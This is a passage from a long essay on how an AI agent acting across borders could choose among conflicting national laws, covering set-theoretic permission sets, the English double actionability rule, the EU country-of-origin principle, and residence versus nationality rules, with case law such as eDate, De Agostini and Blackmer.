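The advice to obey the strictest law works only if the applicable laws can be ranked from most lenient to most restrictive, and often they can't be. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, objects that treating law as a stable guide to a society's values overlooks "the potential for conflicting legal regimes". How much trouble this causes an agent depends on how the laws conflict, which basic set theory helps clarify.

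### Permitted acts as sets

Each applicable law divides the courses of action open to the agent, including doing nothing, into those it permits and those it forbids. P₁ is the set that the first law permits, P₂ is the set that the second law permits, and so on. These sets account for duties too, because a law that requires something forbids every course of action that leaves it out.

Under cumulative compliance, an agent may choose only acts that every applicable law permits. One law is the strictest only if every other law permits whatever it permits. An agent that obeys that law then obeys them all. If there is no such law, each law permits something that another forbids, so obeying any one of them doesn't guarantee obeying the rest.

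### Ages, advertisements and old records

Suppose three laws apply to the same sale of beer and set minimum ages of 16, 18 and 21, as Germany, Britain and the United States do. Anyone who is at least 21 meets all three minimums, so the agent can obey all three laws by following the strictest one. Speed limits and limits on a chemical in food work the same way, and people who recommend obeying the strictest law probably have rules like these in mind.

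Suppose one country bans advertisements for alcohol but allows them for gambling, while another does the opposite. An agent is planning a casino bar's advertising campaign, which people in both countries will see. If it follows only the first law, it could advertise the gambling and break the second. Neither law is stricter than the other, but the agent can obey both by advertising only the food. The avocado rules were similar. A fruit could pass either the federal test or California's and fail the other, but fruit left on the tree long enough passed both.

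A duty in one law can make it impossible to obey a ban in another. If one law requires a bank to keep a customer's records for at least five years and another requires it to delete them after three, no retention period satisfies both, and the bank faces a true conflict. If the second law allows seven years instead, the bank can obey both by keeping the records for five to seven years. Even then, neither law is stricter, because the first permits the bank to keep the records for ten years and the second permits it to delete them after one.

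Lawmakers sometimes write exceptions to avoid such conflicts, but often only for duties under their own laws. The GDPR lets a company refuse a request to erase personal data when EU or member state law requires the company to keep it. A duty under American law to keep the data does not qualify for this exception.

Laws can also be compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose a hospital's agent has to store one copy of a patient's file in a data center in Frankfurt, Singapore or Virginia. One law rules out Virginia, another rules out Frankfurt, and a third rules out Singapore. For any two of these laws, one location satisfies both, but no location satisfies all three. An agent that compared the laws only two at a time would miss this conflict.

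Suppose several laws limit only how long a record is kept. If any two of them can be satisfied by the same retention period, some period satisfies them all, because the longest minimum and the shortest maximum come from at most two laws. Checking pairs is therefore enough when the laws only set upper and lower limits on one quantity, but an agent can't rely on it in general.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on the legal philosopher Alf Ross's 1958 classification of conflicts between rules. Two rules conflict directly when they give opposite verdicts on the same behavior. They conflict indirectly when one covers a special case of the other, as when one law bans publishing anyone's criminal record and another requires the publication of fraud convictions. In an intersecting conflict, the rules overlap, but each also covers behavior that the other doesn't.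 For example, if one law requires courts to publish their judgments and another bans publishing anything about children, a court can obey both until it decides a case about a child. An agent therefore needs to know where two laws overlap.

### Refusing, and refusing too late

If laws only banned actions, an agent could comply with every country's law by doing nothing. Once even one law imposes a duty, doing nothing may be illegal, and there may be no option that complies with every law. *Superintelligence and Law* counts fulfilling positive legal obligations as part of an agent's compliance. On that view, an agent responsible for a company's payroll fails to comply with the law if it declines to pay the wages.

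Many duties begin only when somebody starts an activity. A bank that never opens an account for a customer has no records of that account to keep, so refusing at the start may satisfy every law even when refusing later does not. Suppose an agent selling a flat in Lisbon for its user accepts the buyer's money and then discovers that the buyer is on a foreign sanctions list. The foreign law may forbid it both to complete the sale and to return the money, while Portuguese law requires it to do one or the other. The agent could have obeyed both laws by turning the buyer away before accepting the money.

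So the agent should check the whole plan, including how it would stop, before taking any step that it cannot reverse. This will not catch everything, because the government may add the buyer to the list after the money arrives.

### Rules that nobody can rank

Many legal rules determine whether a contract is valid or who owns a house. Because these rules do not permit or forbid anything, it makes little sense to ask which country's version is stricter.

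Markovich, in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws* (2019), tells the true story of Sándor Farkas, who moved to France and left his house in Hungary. He lived in France with a French woman for decades and exchanged his Hungarian citizenship for French. When he died, his siblings went to a Hungarian notary to claim the house. Van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues, in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System* (2023), turn this into a worked example in which French law gives the house to the woman and Hungarian law gives it to the siblings. Neither law is stricter overall, because each favors one side at the other's expense, and the notary can't avoid the conflict by giving the house to nobody.

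Contracts raise the same difficulty. *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems* (Li, Balke et al., 2013) describes a British software company and an Italian customer who want to agree in advance on compensation for poor performance. The Italian Civil Code lets a judge reduce the agreed sum if it is excessive or if the party at fault has carried out part of the contract. English judges can refuse to enforce a clause they regard as a penalty, but they cannot reduce the sum. The Italian rule favours whichever company owes the money at the other's expense. If each company had its own agent, the two agents could reasonably disagree about which law was stricter.

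Li and colleagues wrote a program that runs the same series of events through a model of each country's law. It keeps track of what the law permits, what it requires and which acts have legal force. Signing a document without the required witnesses, for example, may be permitted but have no legal force. The program reports a conflict whenever something holds under one law but not the other, but it does not rank the two laws. They also used European privacy law as a case study in *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems* (2013). Such a program could warn the two companies about the compensation clause, and they might then agree on which country's courts should handle any claim.

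### When two laws must agree

Combining laws raises the standard under cumulative compliance, but it can also lower it. For more than a century, English courts combined laws in a way that lowered the standard when somebody sued over a wrong committed abroad.

The rule came from *Phillips v. Eyre* (1870). As governor of Jamaica, Edward Eyre had brutally put down an uprising there, and Phillips sued him in England for assault and false imprisonment. Jamaica's legislature had meanwhile passed an act, with Eyre's assent, that protected officials from such claims. The English court held that a claim over a foreign wrong could succeed only if English law would have allowed it had the wrong happened in England, and if the law of the place where it happened had not justified the conduct. Phillips lost because of the Jamaican act.

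A century later, the House of Lords' *Boys v. Chaplin* (1971) dealt with a road accident in Malta between two members of the British armed forces who normally lived in England. Maltese law allowed the injured man £53 for his financial losses, and English law allowed another £2,250 for pain and suffering. The judges unanimously allowed him both sums, but their reasons differed so much that lawyers struggled to work out what they had decided. Three of the five still held that a claim should generally succeed only if the defendant was liable under both laws, a requirement known as double actionability. One of those three, Lord Hodson, accepted that the claim for pain and suffering would have failed without an exception to the rule.

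In 1990, Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, called the basic rule "favourable to the wrongdoer" in *Choice of Law in Tort and Delict*. A claimant could never recover more than the less generous law allowed, and a defendant could use any defense that either law offered.

A defendant was liable only for acts that both laws condemned. The acts that carried no liability therefore form the union of P₁ and P₂, which is usually much larger than their intersection. An AI agent built on this pattern would refuse an act only if every applicable law forbade it. It would publish the report on the German man, because California law allows it.

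Some people the commissions consulted defended double actionability, arguing that it kept British courts from having to give decisive weight to foreign laws with radically different purposes. Parliament abolished the rule for most claims in 1995 but kept it for defamation. Arnold-Dwyer explains in *Privy Council on Double Actionability and Renvoi in Tort* that in defamation cases it protects English publishers from potentially draconian foreign laws.

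The rule also survives in Bermuda. Arnold-Dwyer describes a case there in which a court applied it in November 2025. A man named Ivanishvili had sued a Credit Suisse subsidiary over fraudulent assurances that one of the bank's employees gave him in Georgia. His fraud claim was good under Bermudian law but failed because he had missed Georgia's three-year deadline. He won on a separate claim for breach of contract.

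Extradition follows a similar pattern. Under the rule of double criminality, a country generally hands over a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (Lloyd-Jones and Leggatt, 2025). American prosecutors accused El-Khouri, who lived in Britain, of buying secrets about mergers involving American companies and making nearly $2 million by betting on their share prices through a British broker.

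Insider dealing is a crime in both countries, but the rule still helped El-Khouri because almost everything he had allegedly done took place in Britain. The judges held that courts should imagine the British events happening in America and the American ones in Britain, then ask whether British law would punish somebody for that. They wrote that Britain should allow other states the jurisdiction it claims for itself "but no more". The court quashed the extradition order, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) reported.

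A designer could use a mirror-image test to decide which foreign laws an agent should fairly have to obey. The agent would ask whether its home country would regulate the same act if the two countries' positions were reversed. This would exclude some overreaching laws without excluding every law that a foreign state can't enforce. But the test requires the agent to have a home country, and an agent from a country that claims sweeping powers abroad would have to accept equally sweeping claims from other countries.

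British courts also compare conduct in these cases, rather than the two countries' definitions of an offense. An agent comparing laws should probably do the same, since two statutes against "insider dealing" may cover different trades.

### What logicians do with conflicting laws

Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) separates legal norms from the obligations that follow from them. Norms can conflict without logical inconsistency, but nobody can be obligated both to do something and not to do it, so someone must first resolve the conflict between the norms. German and American law can therefore conflict indefinitely, but an agent cannot consistently adopt the conflicting rules of both countries as its own duties.

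Within one country, lawyers resolve many conflicts with principles inherited from Roman law: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific law over a general one. Markovich points out that these principles rely on an order that exists before the dispute begins. No such order exists among countries, which recognize each other's legal systems as equals.

Her model of choice of law fills the gap without relying on strictness. An ordinary legal rule connects a situation with a duty, whereas a choice-of-law rule connects a type of case with an entire legal system. Lawmakers write choice-of-law rules by ranking the facts of the case. For an inheritance, Hungary put the dead man's citizenship first, so the notary had to turn to French law. France put the location first when the estate included land or a house, so its rules pointed back to Hungary. The two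 countries' rules could have referred the case back and forth forever, but Hungarian law accepted the reference back (called renvoi), and the notary applied Hungarian inheritance law. Markovich wonders what would have happened if the woman had started proceedings in France.

Van Berkel and colleagues formalize this kind of reasoning as a proof system. For any set of facts, each country's choice-of-law rules select exactly one legal system. A chain of references ends when it returns to a country already in the chain, though some countries set a limit that ends it sooner. One duty can give rise to another only within a single country's law, so the proof system never mixes a French duty with a Hungarian one.

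An earlier model in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law* (Dung and Sartor, 2011) also has the judge apply only the selected law, so conflicts between countries' laws are "solved by being put aside". Rotolo and Sartor think this is mostly right but too simple (*Logical Models for Private International Law*, 2024). An Italian judge who applies American contract law may still have to respect the Italian constitution, and many American states choose between laws by a method that openly recognizes genuine conflicts.

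Rotolo and Sartor describe two ways of reasoning when rules still conflict. A credulous reasoner picks one consistent set of conclusions, while a sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion on the disputed point until it knows which rule has priority. Scepticism does not help the bank, even if it sounds safer for an AI agent, because the bank has to do something with its records while it waits for an answer.

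Kolt and colleagues would likewise have an AI system select a single jurisdiction. This removes the need for a strictest law, but it means giving up on obeying every applicable law, and it helps little when two countries' criminal laws apply to the same act.

### Possible repairs

A designer who wants to keep cumulative compliance could tell the agent to obey bans and ignore duties. The agent could then always refuse a task at the outset, but it would also ignore duties to pay wages or report accidents. The line between bans and duties also depends on wording. A duty to keep records for five years is a ban on deleting them sooner, and a duty to delete them after three years is a ban on holding them longer. A bank that already has the records can't obey both bans. Obeying only bans also wouldn't produce a strictest law, since the advertising rules were already bans.

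The agent could instead rank laws by the harm they prevent. If the five-year rule helps the police trace stolen money and the three-year rule protects customers from data theft, the agent would estimate which matters more and follow that law. This is sensible when the laws truly conflict, because the agent has to break one of them and can choose the less harmful breach. It is much worse as a general rule, because the agent would break laws it could have obeyed. If it thought alcohol more harmful than gambling, it would follow the ban on alcohol advertisements and break the ban on gambling advertisements, even though it could follow both.

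Countries also disagree about what counts as harm, as Germany and California do over the man's old conviction. A developer that decided this for its agents would be choosing values for everyone, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Asking a human helps most when the human can change the situation. The casino bar may agree to drop the gambling advertisements, the hospital may find a fourth data center, and a regulator can sometimes grant an exemption, which adds an act to the set its law permits. A lawyer may also notice that the agent has misread a statute and that the laws don't conflict.

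If the retention and deletion rules do conflict and no exemption is available, a manager's approval does not make any of the options lawful. A manager who tells the bank's agent to keep the records for five years and ignore the deletion rule has chosen a governing law, quite possibly the law of the country where the manager works.

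## The deployer's home law

A designer could avoid many conflicts between countries' laws by telling the agent to follow only the law of the country where its deployer is based. The European Union has long applied a version of this approach, called the country-of-origin rule, to television channels and websites. A provider whose service is lawful in its home state may offer it in the other participating states.

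### One law, known in advance

A deployer knows where its own offices are, so under a home-law rule it can find out before launch which law its agent must follow. Lawyers in one country can review the agent, which matters to a small company that can't afford lawyers in fifty. The rule also doesn't depend on the user's location, which users can lie about, as Vinton Cerf warned in the Yahoo case. One country's laws can still contradict each other, but that country has courts and settled principles for resolving such conflicts.

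The home state is also best placed to supervise the company. Its regulator can demand records, question engineers and order a change to the agent that takes effect everywhere. Ofcom can't do any of this to 4chan. Even an agent that obeys the law voluntarily needs supervision, because it may misread the law or its deployer may have built it badly.

### Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive

The EU adopted the rule for online services in the E-Commerce Directive (*Directive 2000/31/EC*, 2000). It covers services that companies normally charge for and provide electronically, at a distance, at a customer's individual request. It also covers free services that form part of a business, such as search engines, so it probably applies to most AI agents that European companies offer online.

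Under Article 3, the state where a provider is established must make sure the service complies with that state's law. The other member states may not restrict the service by adding rules of their own. Both obligations apply only within the directive's "coordinated field", which includes rules on starting and running an online service, such as licensing, advertising, content, contracts and liability. It excludes rules about goods, their delivery and anything a company does offline.

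A company's home is the place where it actually does business from a fixed base. The location of its servers doesn't count, and neither do the places where people can open its website. This definition avoids the trouble Dow Jones had with server locations in the Gutnick case. If a company has several offices, its home is the office that provides the service in question. If that is unclear, its home is wherever the company centers its activities for that service.

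Even in the EU, an agent could not follow its deployer's law alone, because the directive has many exceptions. It does not apply at all to tax, data protection, cartels or gambling. Article 3 also leaves out copyright, consumer contracts and whether a company may send unsolicited advertising by email. A Czech company's agent selling headphones to a shopper in Lyon could therefore follow Czech law on how to advertise them, but it could not deprive the shopper of the mandatory protections of French contract law.

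A member state can also act against a particular service from elsewhere in the EU to protect public policy, public health, public security or consumers. Public policy includes fighting crime and protecting children. The service must be causing harm or creating a serious risk of it, and the measure must be proportionate. The state must first ask the provider's home state to act. If the home state does nothing, or too little, the complaining state must notify it and the European Commission before taking its own measures. In an emergency it can act first and notify them afterwards. Court proceedings and criminal investigations need not follow this procedure.

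### Swedish children and a channel in London

The directive took broadcasting law as its model. Since the Television without Frontiers directive of 1989, broadcasters in the EU have had to obey the rules of the country they broadcast from, not the countries they broadcast to. According to European Sources Online, channels such as the London-based TV3 used EU law to get around Sweden's ban on television advertising to children. A Swedish diplomat objected to using such a powerful medium "as artillery against children".

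The dispute over a commercial for a children's magazine about dinosaurs reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *De Agostini* (1997). Britain's television regulator had approved the commercial, according to IRIS's *Three Swedish TV Cases Interpreting the `Television without Frontiers' Directive*, and it had caused no trouble elsewhere in the EU. European Voice (1997) reported that no other EU country had a general ban on advertising to children under 12.

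The court held that Sweden could not apply its ban on advertising to children to broadcasters based in Britain. Hillerström (1999), in *The Market Court's Judgement in the De Agostini-Case*, explains that the directive already had a complete set of rules on such advertising, which the British regulator was enforcing, so Sweden's ban would have regulated the same commercial twice. The directive covered misleading advertising only in part, so Sweden could apply its own rules on that subject to foreign broadcasts, as long as it respected the free movement of services.

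A Swedish court applied the ruling in 1998. It decided that Sweden could enforce its ban on advertising to children against TV4, a Swedish channel, but not against TV3. It also banned the commercial in this case because it was misleading. Sweden could therefore still act against misleading claims, but its ban on advertising to children now bound mainly its own broadcasters.

A channel's home state was harder to identify when it had offices in several countries. A 1997 amendment, which Lexploria reproduces, made establishment the main test, based on practical signs such as where the channel has its head office and where it usually makes programming decisions. The current law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010, keeps this approach. If the head office and the editors are in different countries, the home state is usually the one where the staff who work on the programs are located.

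The directive also has a procedure against companies that settle in one state to escape the stricter rules of another. Suppose a channel in one country aims its programs wholly or mostly at Sweden. Sweden can ask the home state to have the channel follow the stricter Swedish rules, and the home state must report back within two months. If the result is unsatisfactory, Sweden can act against the channel directly, but it needs the Commission's approval and evidence that the channel settled abroad to avoid the Swedish rules.

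This has been hard to use. In January 2018 the Commission refused to let Sweden apply its ban on alcohol advertising to two broadcasters based in Britain, because Sweden had not shown that they had set up there to avoid the ban. A revision later that year removed the need to prove the broadcaster's intent. The Commission has until 19 December 2026 to evaluate how the directive has worked and propose any necessary changes.

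### An old murder on an Austrian website

The CJEU's *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011) closely resembles the case of the German man. In 1993, a German court sentenced a man, identified only as X, to life imprisonment for murdering a well-known actor. An Austrian company's website kept a 1999 report that named him and described his appeal. He was released on parole in 2008, and he asked the German courts to stop the company from using his full name in connection with the crime.

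The CJEU first decided where he could sue. It held that someone in his position can claim for all the harm in the courts of the country where the publisher is established or where he has the center of his interests, usually where he lives. The judges reasoned that a publisher knows whom it is writing about and can foresee where that person might sue. The Australian judges had relied on much the same point in Gutnick.

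The German court had also asked whether Article 3 meant that Austrian law governed the private claim because the website was Austrian, or that German law could govern but be applied no more strictly than Austrian law. The CJEU decided that Article 3 is not a choice-of-law rule, so Germany could keep using its own rules to select the governing law. Whatever law those rules selected, the website must not face stricter requirements than under Austrian law, unless one of the directive's exceptions applied.

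If German law governs, someone suing an Austrian website in Germany therefore needs a claim that succeeds under both German and Austrian law, much as claimants did under the English rule of double actionability. This is strange for a victim who can sue at home but may not get the full protection of the law there.

X's own case did not depend on this, because the German court had explained that his claim would fail under German law anyway. The agent's report could still be unlawful in Germany, because the Austrian site had kept an old news report in its archive, whereas the agent would be writing a new one 20 years later.

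### General laws and individual orders

In 2021 Austria required all but the smallest online platforms, foreign ones included, to set up procedures for complaints about illegal content, publish regular reports and appoint a representative with enough German to deal with the authorities. Fines could reach €10 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a member state may not subject a communication platform* (2023). Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are in Ireland, asked the Austrian regulator to declare that the law didn't cover them, and went to court when it refused.

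In *Google Ireland and Others* (2023), the CJEU decided that a state can't use the derogation procedure to impose general duties on a whole category of platforms. Article 3 allows measures against "a given information society service", which suggests a service the state can identify. A state also can't ask the home state to deal with a provider without knowing who the provider is. The court added that if Austria could impose such duties, platforms would have to follow the laws of their home state and of every state where they had users, which the directive was meant to prevent.

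French age checks for pornography sites are a harder case for the rule. France makes it a crime to let minors see pornography, and a 2021 decree enabled its regulator to order sites to verify users' ages. Two Czech companies, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, challenged the decree, arguing that only Czech law applied to them.

The court ruled on 16 June 2026. The CJEU's *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026) presents the ruling as a qualified win for France. The companies also won an important point, which García Vidal (2026) stresses in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, that criminal laws are not exempt from the country-of-origin rule merely because they are criminal. France therefore can't impose its general ban directly on sites established elsewhere in the EU. It can send an order to a particular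 site, provided it first asks the Czech Republic to act and then notifies both the Czech Republic and the Commission.

The judges left the French court to check whether France had followed the procedure. However, they accepted that age checks are proportionate if a site has not taken the child-protection steps the audiovisual directive requires, according to the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) notes that an order France failed to notify would be unenforceable against the companies, and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's newer law on online platforms, leaves Article 3 in place.

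Because of the distinction between general laws and individual orders, an agent run by a Czech company would not have to search French law for every rule in the coordinated field. It would follow Czech law and any valid order that another member state had sent its deployer, and the deployer could keep a list of those orders. But a French criminal statute would not bind the agent until France had sent the company an order, even if the statute clearly covered what the agent was doing.

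### The Polish plumber

In January 2004 the European Commission proposed extending the country-of-origin rule to services in general, including many provided in person. Builders or hairdressers working temporarily in another member state would mostly have followed their home country's rules. The proposal was named after Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner responsible. Ten countries, most of them much poorer than the existing members, joined the EU that May.

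Opponents in France invented the Polish plumber, who would work in Paris under Polish rules and take a French plumber's job. This was partly unfair, because an earlier directive guaranteed the host country's minimum wage to workers whose employers sent them abroad, and the proposal left that guarantee in place. But the proposal would have stopped host countries from demanding some of the registrations and documents that inspectors used to check on foreign firms, and unions had reason to doubt that Polish inspectors would put much effort into checking building sites in France.

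Tens of thousands of people marched against the proposal in Brussels in March 2005. Two months later, French voters rejected the proposed EU constitution. The plumber had featured heavily in the campaign, though voters had many other reasons too. In February 2006 the European Parliament removed the country-of-origin rule from the draft directive. The final version, passed that December, requires host countries to let foreign providers work freely, but allows them to apply their own rules where these are non-discriminatory, proportionate and necessary for public policy, public security, public health or the environment. It does not affect labor law.

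The same principle had caused far less public anger in 2000, when it covered only online services. Few people thought a foreign website would take their job. AI agents are online services in law, but they may do the work of a bookkeeper or a customer service clerk, so they could provoke the same reaction as the plumber. An agent's compliance with Delaware law would probably not reassure a French bookkeeper who loses clients to it.

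### What makes the rule work in Europe

EU countries accept each other's supervision partly because they share minimum standards. Sweden had to allow British advertisements aimed at children, but Britain enforced European rules on them. The GDPR also sets common rules on personal data. A company's home law in the EU is therefore partly European law, and the differences between EU countries' laws are smaller than those between Germany's and California's.

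The E-Commerce Directive also calls on each state to protect everyone in the EU, not only its own citizens. National statutes often protect only people within the country, so an agent that follows its deployer's consumer law may give consumers abroad no protection. A designer could fix this by having the agent treat them as if they lived in the deployer's country, but no regulator there would have a duty to check that it did.

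States that disagree about whether one of them has overreached can take the dispute to a court whose rulings bind them both. Austria lost to the platforms in that court, and France had to accept limits on its age-check law. The derogation procedure also lets a state deal with a harmful service without leaving the arrangement.

Even with all this in place, trust in home-country supervision has limits. Several of the largest platforms have their European companies in Ireland. The Digital Services Act gave the European Commission direct power to supervise platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, evidently because the EU didn't want to leave the biggest companies entirely to the small country where they had settled.

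The United States, China and the EU have much less in common. The United States and most EU countries, but not China, belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires its members to outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse material. The three have no comparable agreement on privacy or political speech.

Countries don't trust each other's supervision much. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. China blocks many American websites and would be very unlikely to accept an agent that followed California law when discussing the Chinese government.

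The World Trade Organization, which hears disputes about trade in services, is the nearest thing to a common court. Antigua used it to challenge American restrictions on online gambling and won an important part of its case in 2005, but the United States did not open its market. The organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

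Without such a court, each country would decide for itself when to make an exception. Germany could accept California law for California's agents except where German interests required otherwise, and then define those interests as it liked, so a company would again have to check German law. The rule also depends heavily on EU membership. After the Brexit transition period ended in 2020, a channel in London could no longer rely on the audiovisual directive to reach viewers in Sweden, even if it kept the same staff, programs and regulator.

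### The report under California law

If the agent follows its deployer's law, it publishes the report on the German man. This rule gives an answer faster than any other candidate. But it doesn't protect the user from prosecution in Dubai, so a loyal agent would at least have to warn the user before publishing.

The man in Germany has a stronger complaint. He can't vote in California, he never agreed to use the company's product, and California's regulators have no duty to protect him. Post made a similar complaint about consent on behalf of the bookseller in Seattle, but the bookseller could stop selling to Singapore. Many of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, so people in most other countries would often be in the same position as the man in Germany.

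The E-Commerce Directive would not protect the company either if he sued in Germany, because it excludes services from providers established outside the EU. A German court could apply German law even where it is stricter than California law. If the company instead offered the agent from an Irish subsidiary, eDate would apply to his privacy claim, and the court could not hold the subsidiary to stricter requirements than those of Irish law. The GDPR would apply in either case if the report came within its scope, since the directive does not cover data protection.

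The deployer's law is a much better guide to how a company should run its agent than to what the agent may do to strangers. One country can reasonably set the rules on testing, security and record-keeping, since having every country inspect the same software would waste a lot of effort. A customer who knowingly picks a foreign service has accepted some of the risk that its home law offers less protection. The man in the report made no such choice, and the company's address has nothing to do with the harm he would suffer.

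## The user's law, by residence or by nationality

"The user's law" could depend on residence or nationality. Under a residence rule, the agent obeys the law of the place where the user lives, or perhaps where the user happens to be, while under a nationality rule it obeys the law of the user's country of citizenship, wherever the user goes. Both rules usually lead to the same country's law, but they can differ for tourists and for the roughly 300 million people who live outside the country where they were born.

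### Where the user lives

A person in Dubai who publishes a web page has to obey UAE law, and it would be odd if having an agent do it changed that. If the agent followed only its deployer's law, users could get it to do things that local law forbids them to do themselves, and it might refuse to help with things that local law allows. A residence rule seems to avoid both problems, and it treats neighbors alike whichever company's agent they use.

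This argument from equality is weaker than it seems, because people who act without an agent can also be subject to laws outside the place where they live. If someone in Dubai emails a threat to a person in Munich, German criminal law can cover the email too. An agent that considered only UAE law would follow fewer laws than its user has to. Treating the agent's acts like the user's own would mean following every law that covers the user, which amounts to cumulative compliance.

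Another argument for residence is democratic accountability. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents should obey the law partly because elected representatives make it. People usually have more say over the law where they live than over the deployer's law. A French citizen in Lyon, for example, can vote for a party that wants to change French privacy law but can't vote in California. In the running example, though, this argument favors nationality. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten UAE residents and can't vote there, but the French user in Dubai can still vote in French elections, and eleven members of France's National Assembly represent citizens abroad. The man in Germany can't vote in either country.

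Courts already apply the consumer's home law to many purchases. Under the EU's Rome I regulation of 2008, the law of the country where a consumer habitually lives normally governs a contract with a business that operates there or aims its activities there. The contract can name another law, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of the home law as a minimum. Citizenship makes no difference, so if a California company markets its agent in Portugal, a Brazilian living in Porto gets Portuguese consumer protection.

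The regulation protects consumers as the weaker party, and a business that chooses to sell in Portugal can learn Portuguese law more easily than each of its customers can learn California's. This is a good reason to apply the user's home law to a dispute between the user and the deployer. It has little bearing on what the agent may do to someone who never signed the contract.

A designer would also have to choose between the law of the user's home and the law of the user's current location. Singapore bans e-cigarettes. If a British tourist there asks an agent to order some to the hotel, an agent that follows the law of the user's home might place the order and get the tourist fined. Location is the better guide for most criminal law, and an internet address usually shows the country. But if only location counted, a user could get around a refusal in Dubai by flying to Paris and asking again.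 For a contract or an inheritance, a weekend trip probably shouldn't change which law applies.

### What follows a citizen abroad

Harry Blackmer, an American, moved to Paris in 1924. The US government wanted him as a witness in a criminal trial, and in 1926 Congress passed an act that let courts summon Americans abroad through a consul. Blackmer ignored two summonses. A court fined him $30,000 for each and ordered payment from property he had left in the United States.

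In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines against Blackmer. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States and had to obey any of its laws that applied to him abroad. Hughes saw no question of international law in this, and he thought that handing Blackmer a notice in Paris did not infringe France's rights.

Hughes added that American courts presume Congress legislates only for American territory unless it shows otherwise. So although Congress has the power to regulate Americans everywhere, most American laws don't apply abroad. An American student in Paris may owe American income tax but can legally order wine at 19. A nationality rule that applied all of American law abroad would make an agent refuse to order the wine, even though neither country's law requires it to refuse.

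Article 113-6 of the French Criminal Code sets a more systematic rule. It covers all of the most serious offenses (*crimes*), such as murder and rape, that a French citizen commits abroad, as the Université Paris Nanterre's *Extraits du code pénal* shows. It generally covers lesser offenses (*délits*), such as theft and fraud, only if the country where they happened also punishes them, according to a worked exercise from UNJF, a French online law school. Using cannabis is a *délit* in France, but a French tourist who buys it legally in Toronto does not break French law.

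This condition works much like the double criminality rule in extradition. It keeps French citizens from having to follow the whole French code in countries with other rules. An agent applying French law abroad must therefore often check local law first.

Under its last paragraph, reproduced in Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), the article also applies to people who became French after the act. An agent can't plan for every passport its user might later acquire, so it could check the user's current one, correctly conclude that French law doesn't apply, and find years later that it does.

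Lawmakers sometimes drop the condition about local law for offenses they consider especially serious. France's *Loi n° 2013-711 du 5 août 2013* (Journal officiel, 2013) did this for human trafficking. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 covers bribes that British citizens pay anywhere in the world, generally whether or not the other country would prosecute. It also covers foreigners who ordinarily live in Britain. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, would have applied French law to citizens and habitual residents who broke arms embargoes abroad. Laws that apply to people abroad therefore often depend on residence as well as nationality.

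### One user, two answers

Suppose the French user in Dubai tells the agent that the German man once cheated them in business and that they want to ruin him. Under a residence rule, the agent follows UAE law and refuses, because even a true report is an offense there if made with that motive.

Under a nationality rule, the agent would probably publish. The man really was convicted, so the user could plead truth as a defense to a French defamation charge, even if the motive was hostile. The GDPR doesn't apply to users abroad just because they are French. It depends mainly on where an organization is based and whether it targets or monitors people in the EU. The man might sue under French privacy law, but a French court would first have to decide whether French law governed his claim, and the user's nationality would not settle that.

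A designer could instead have the agent treat the user as if they were in Paris. The GDPR and French privacy law would then be much harder to disregard, and the agent might well refuse. So "follow the law of the user's nationality" has two versions, which can lead to different decisions about the same report. If the user's motive is harmless, UAE law may allow the report too, and the choice between residence and nationality may not matter.

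Publishing under French law would also leave the user open to arrest, since French nationality is no defense in a Dubai court. French law can apply to French citizens abroad, but it applies in addition to local law. A nationality rule that made the agent ignore local law would resemble some much older legal systems.

### When people carried their law with them

Several of the kingdoms that replaced the Western Roman Empire let different peoples keep their own laws, a practice historians call the personality of laws. A Frank, a Burgundian and a Roman could live in the same town under different rules on marriage, inheritance and injury, and in disputes between them the court often applied the defendant's law. In about 817, Agobard, the archbishop of Lyon, complained to the emperor that five people could walk or sit together, each under a different law.

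The system faded over the next few centuries. Families intermarried until it was hard to say who was a Burgundian, and local courts increasingly applied one custom to everyone in the area.

A different version of law by nationality lasted into the twentieth century. Under agreements called capitulations, Ottoman sultans let European consuls judge disputes among their own nationals by their home country's law. Britain obtained similar rights in China in 1843, after winning the First Opium War, and the United States did so a year later. A Briton accused of a crime in Shanghai faced a British court, and a Chinese merchant with a claim against an American had to take it to an American court. Because the defendant's nationality decided which court heard a case, a dispute involving people from several countries could end up in several courts. In the Ottoman Empire, European diplomats also sold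 their protection to local people, who used it to avoid Ottoman courts and taxes.

The host countries saw this as an insult to their sovereignty and ended it as soon as they were strong enough. Japan, which had signed similar treaties, adopted Western-style legal codes and was free of the treaties by 1899. The Ottoman government abolished the capitulations in 1914, and the Treaty of Lausanne confirmed this in 1923. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943, when China was their wartime ally.

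An agent that followed only its user's national law would bring back the part of this system that host countries hated most. An American's agent in Shanghai would disregard Chinese law, and the city no longer has an American court to hear complaints about it. Agobard's objection also applies, since the agents in one online marketplace could easily have users of a hundred nationalities. A nationality rule is much easier to defend if the agent follows national law as well as local law, but then the rule no longer selects a single law.

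### The law of the flag

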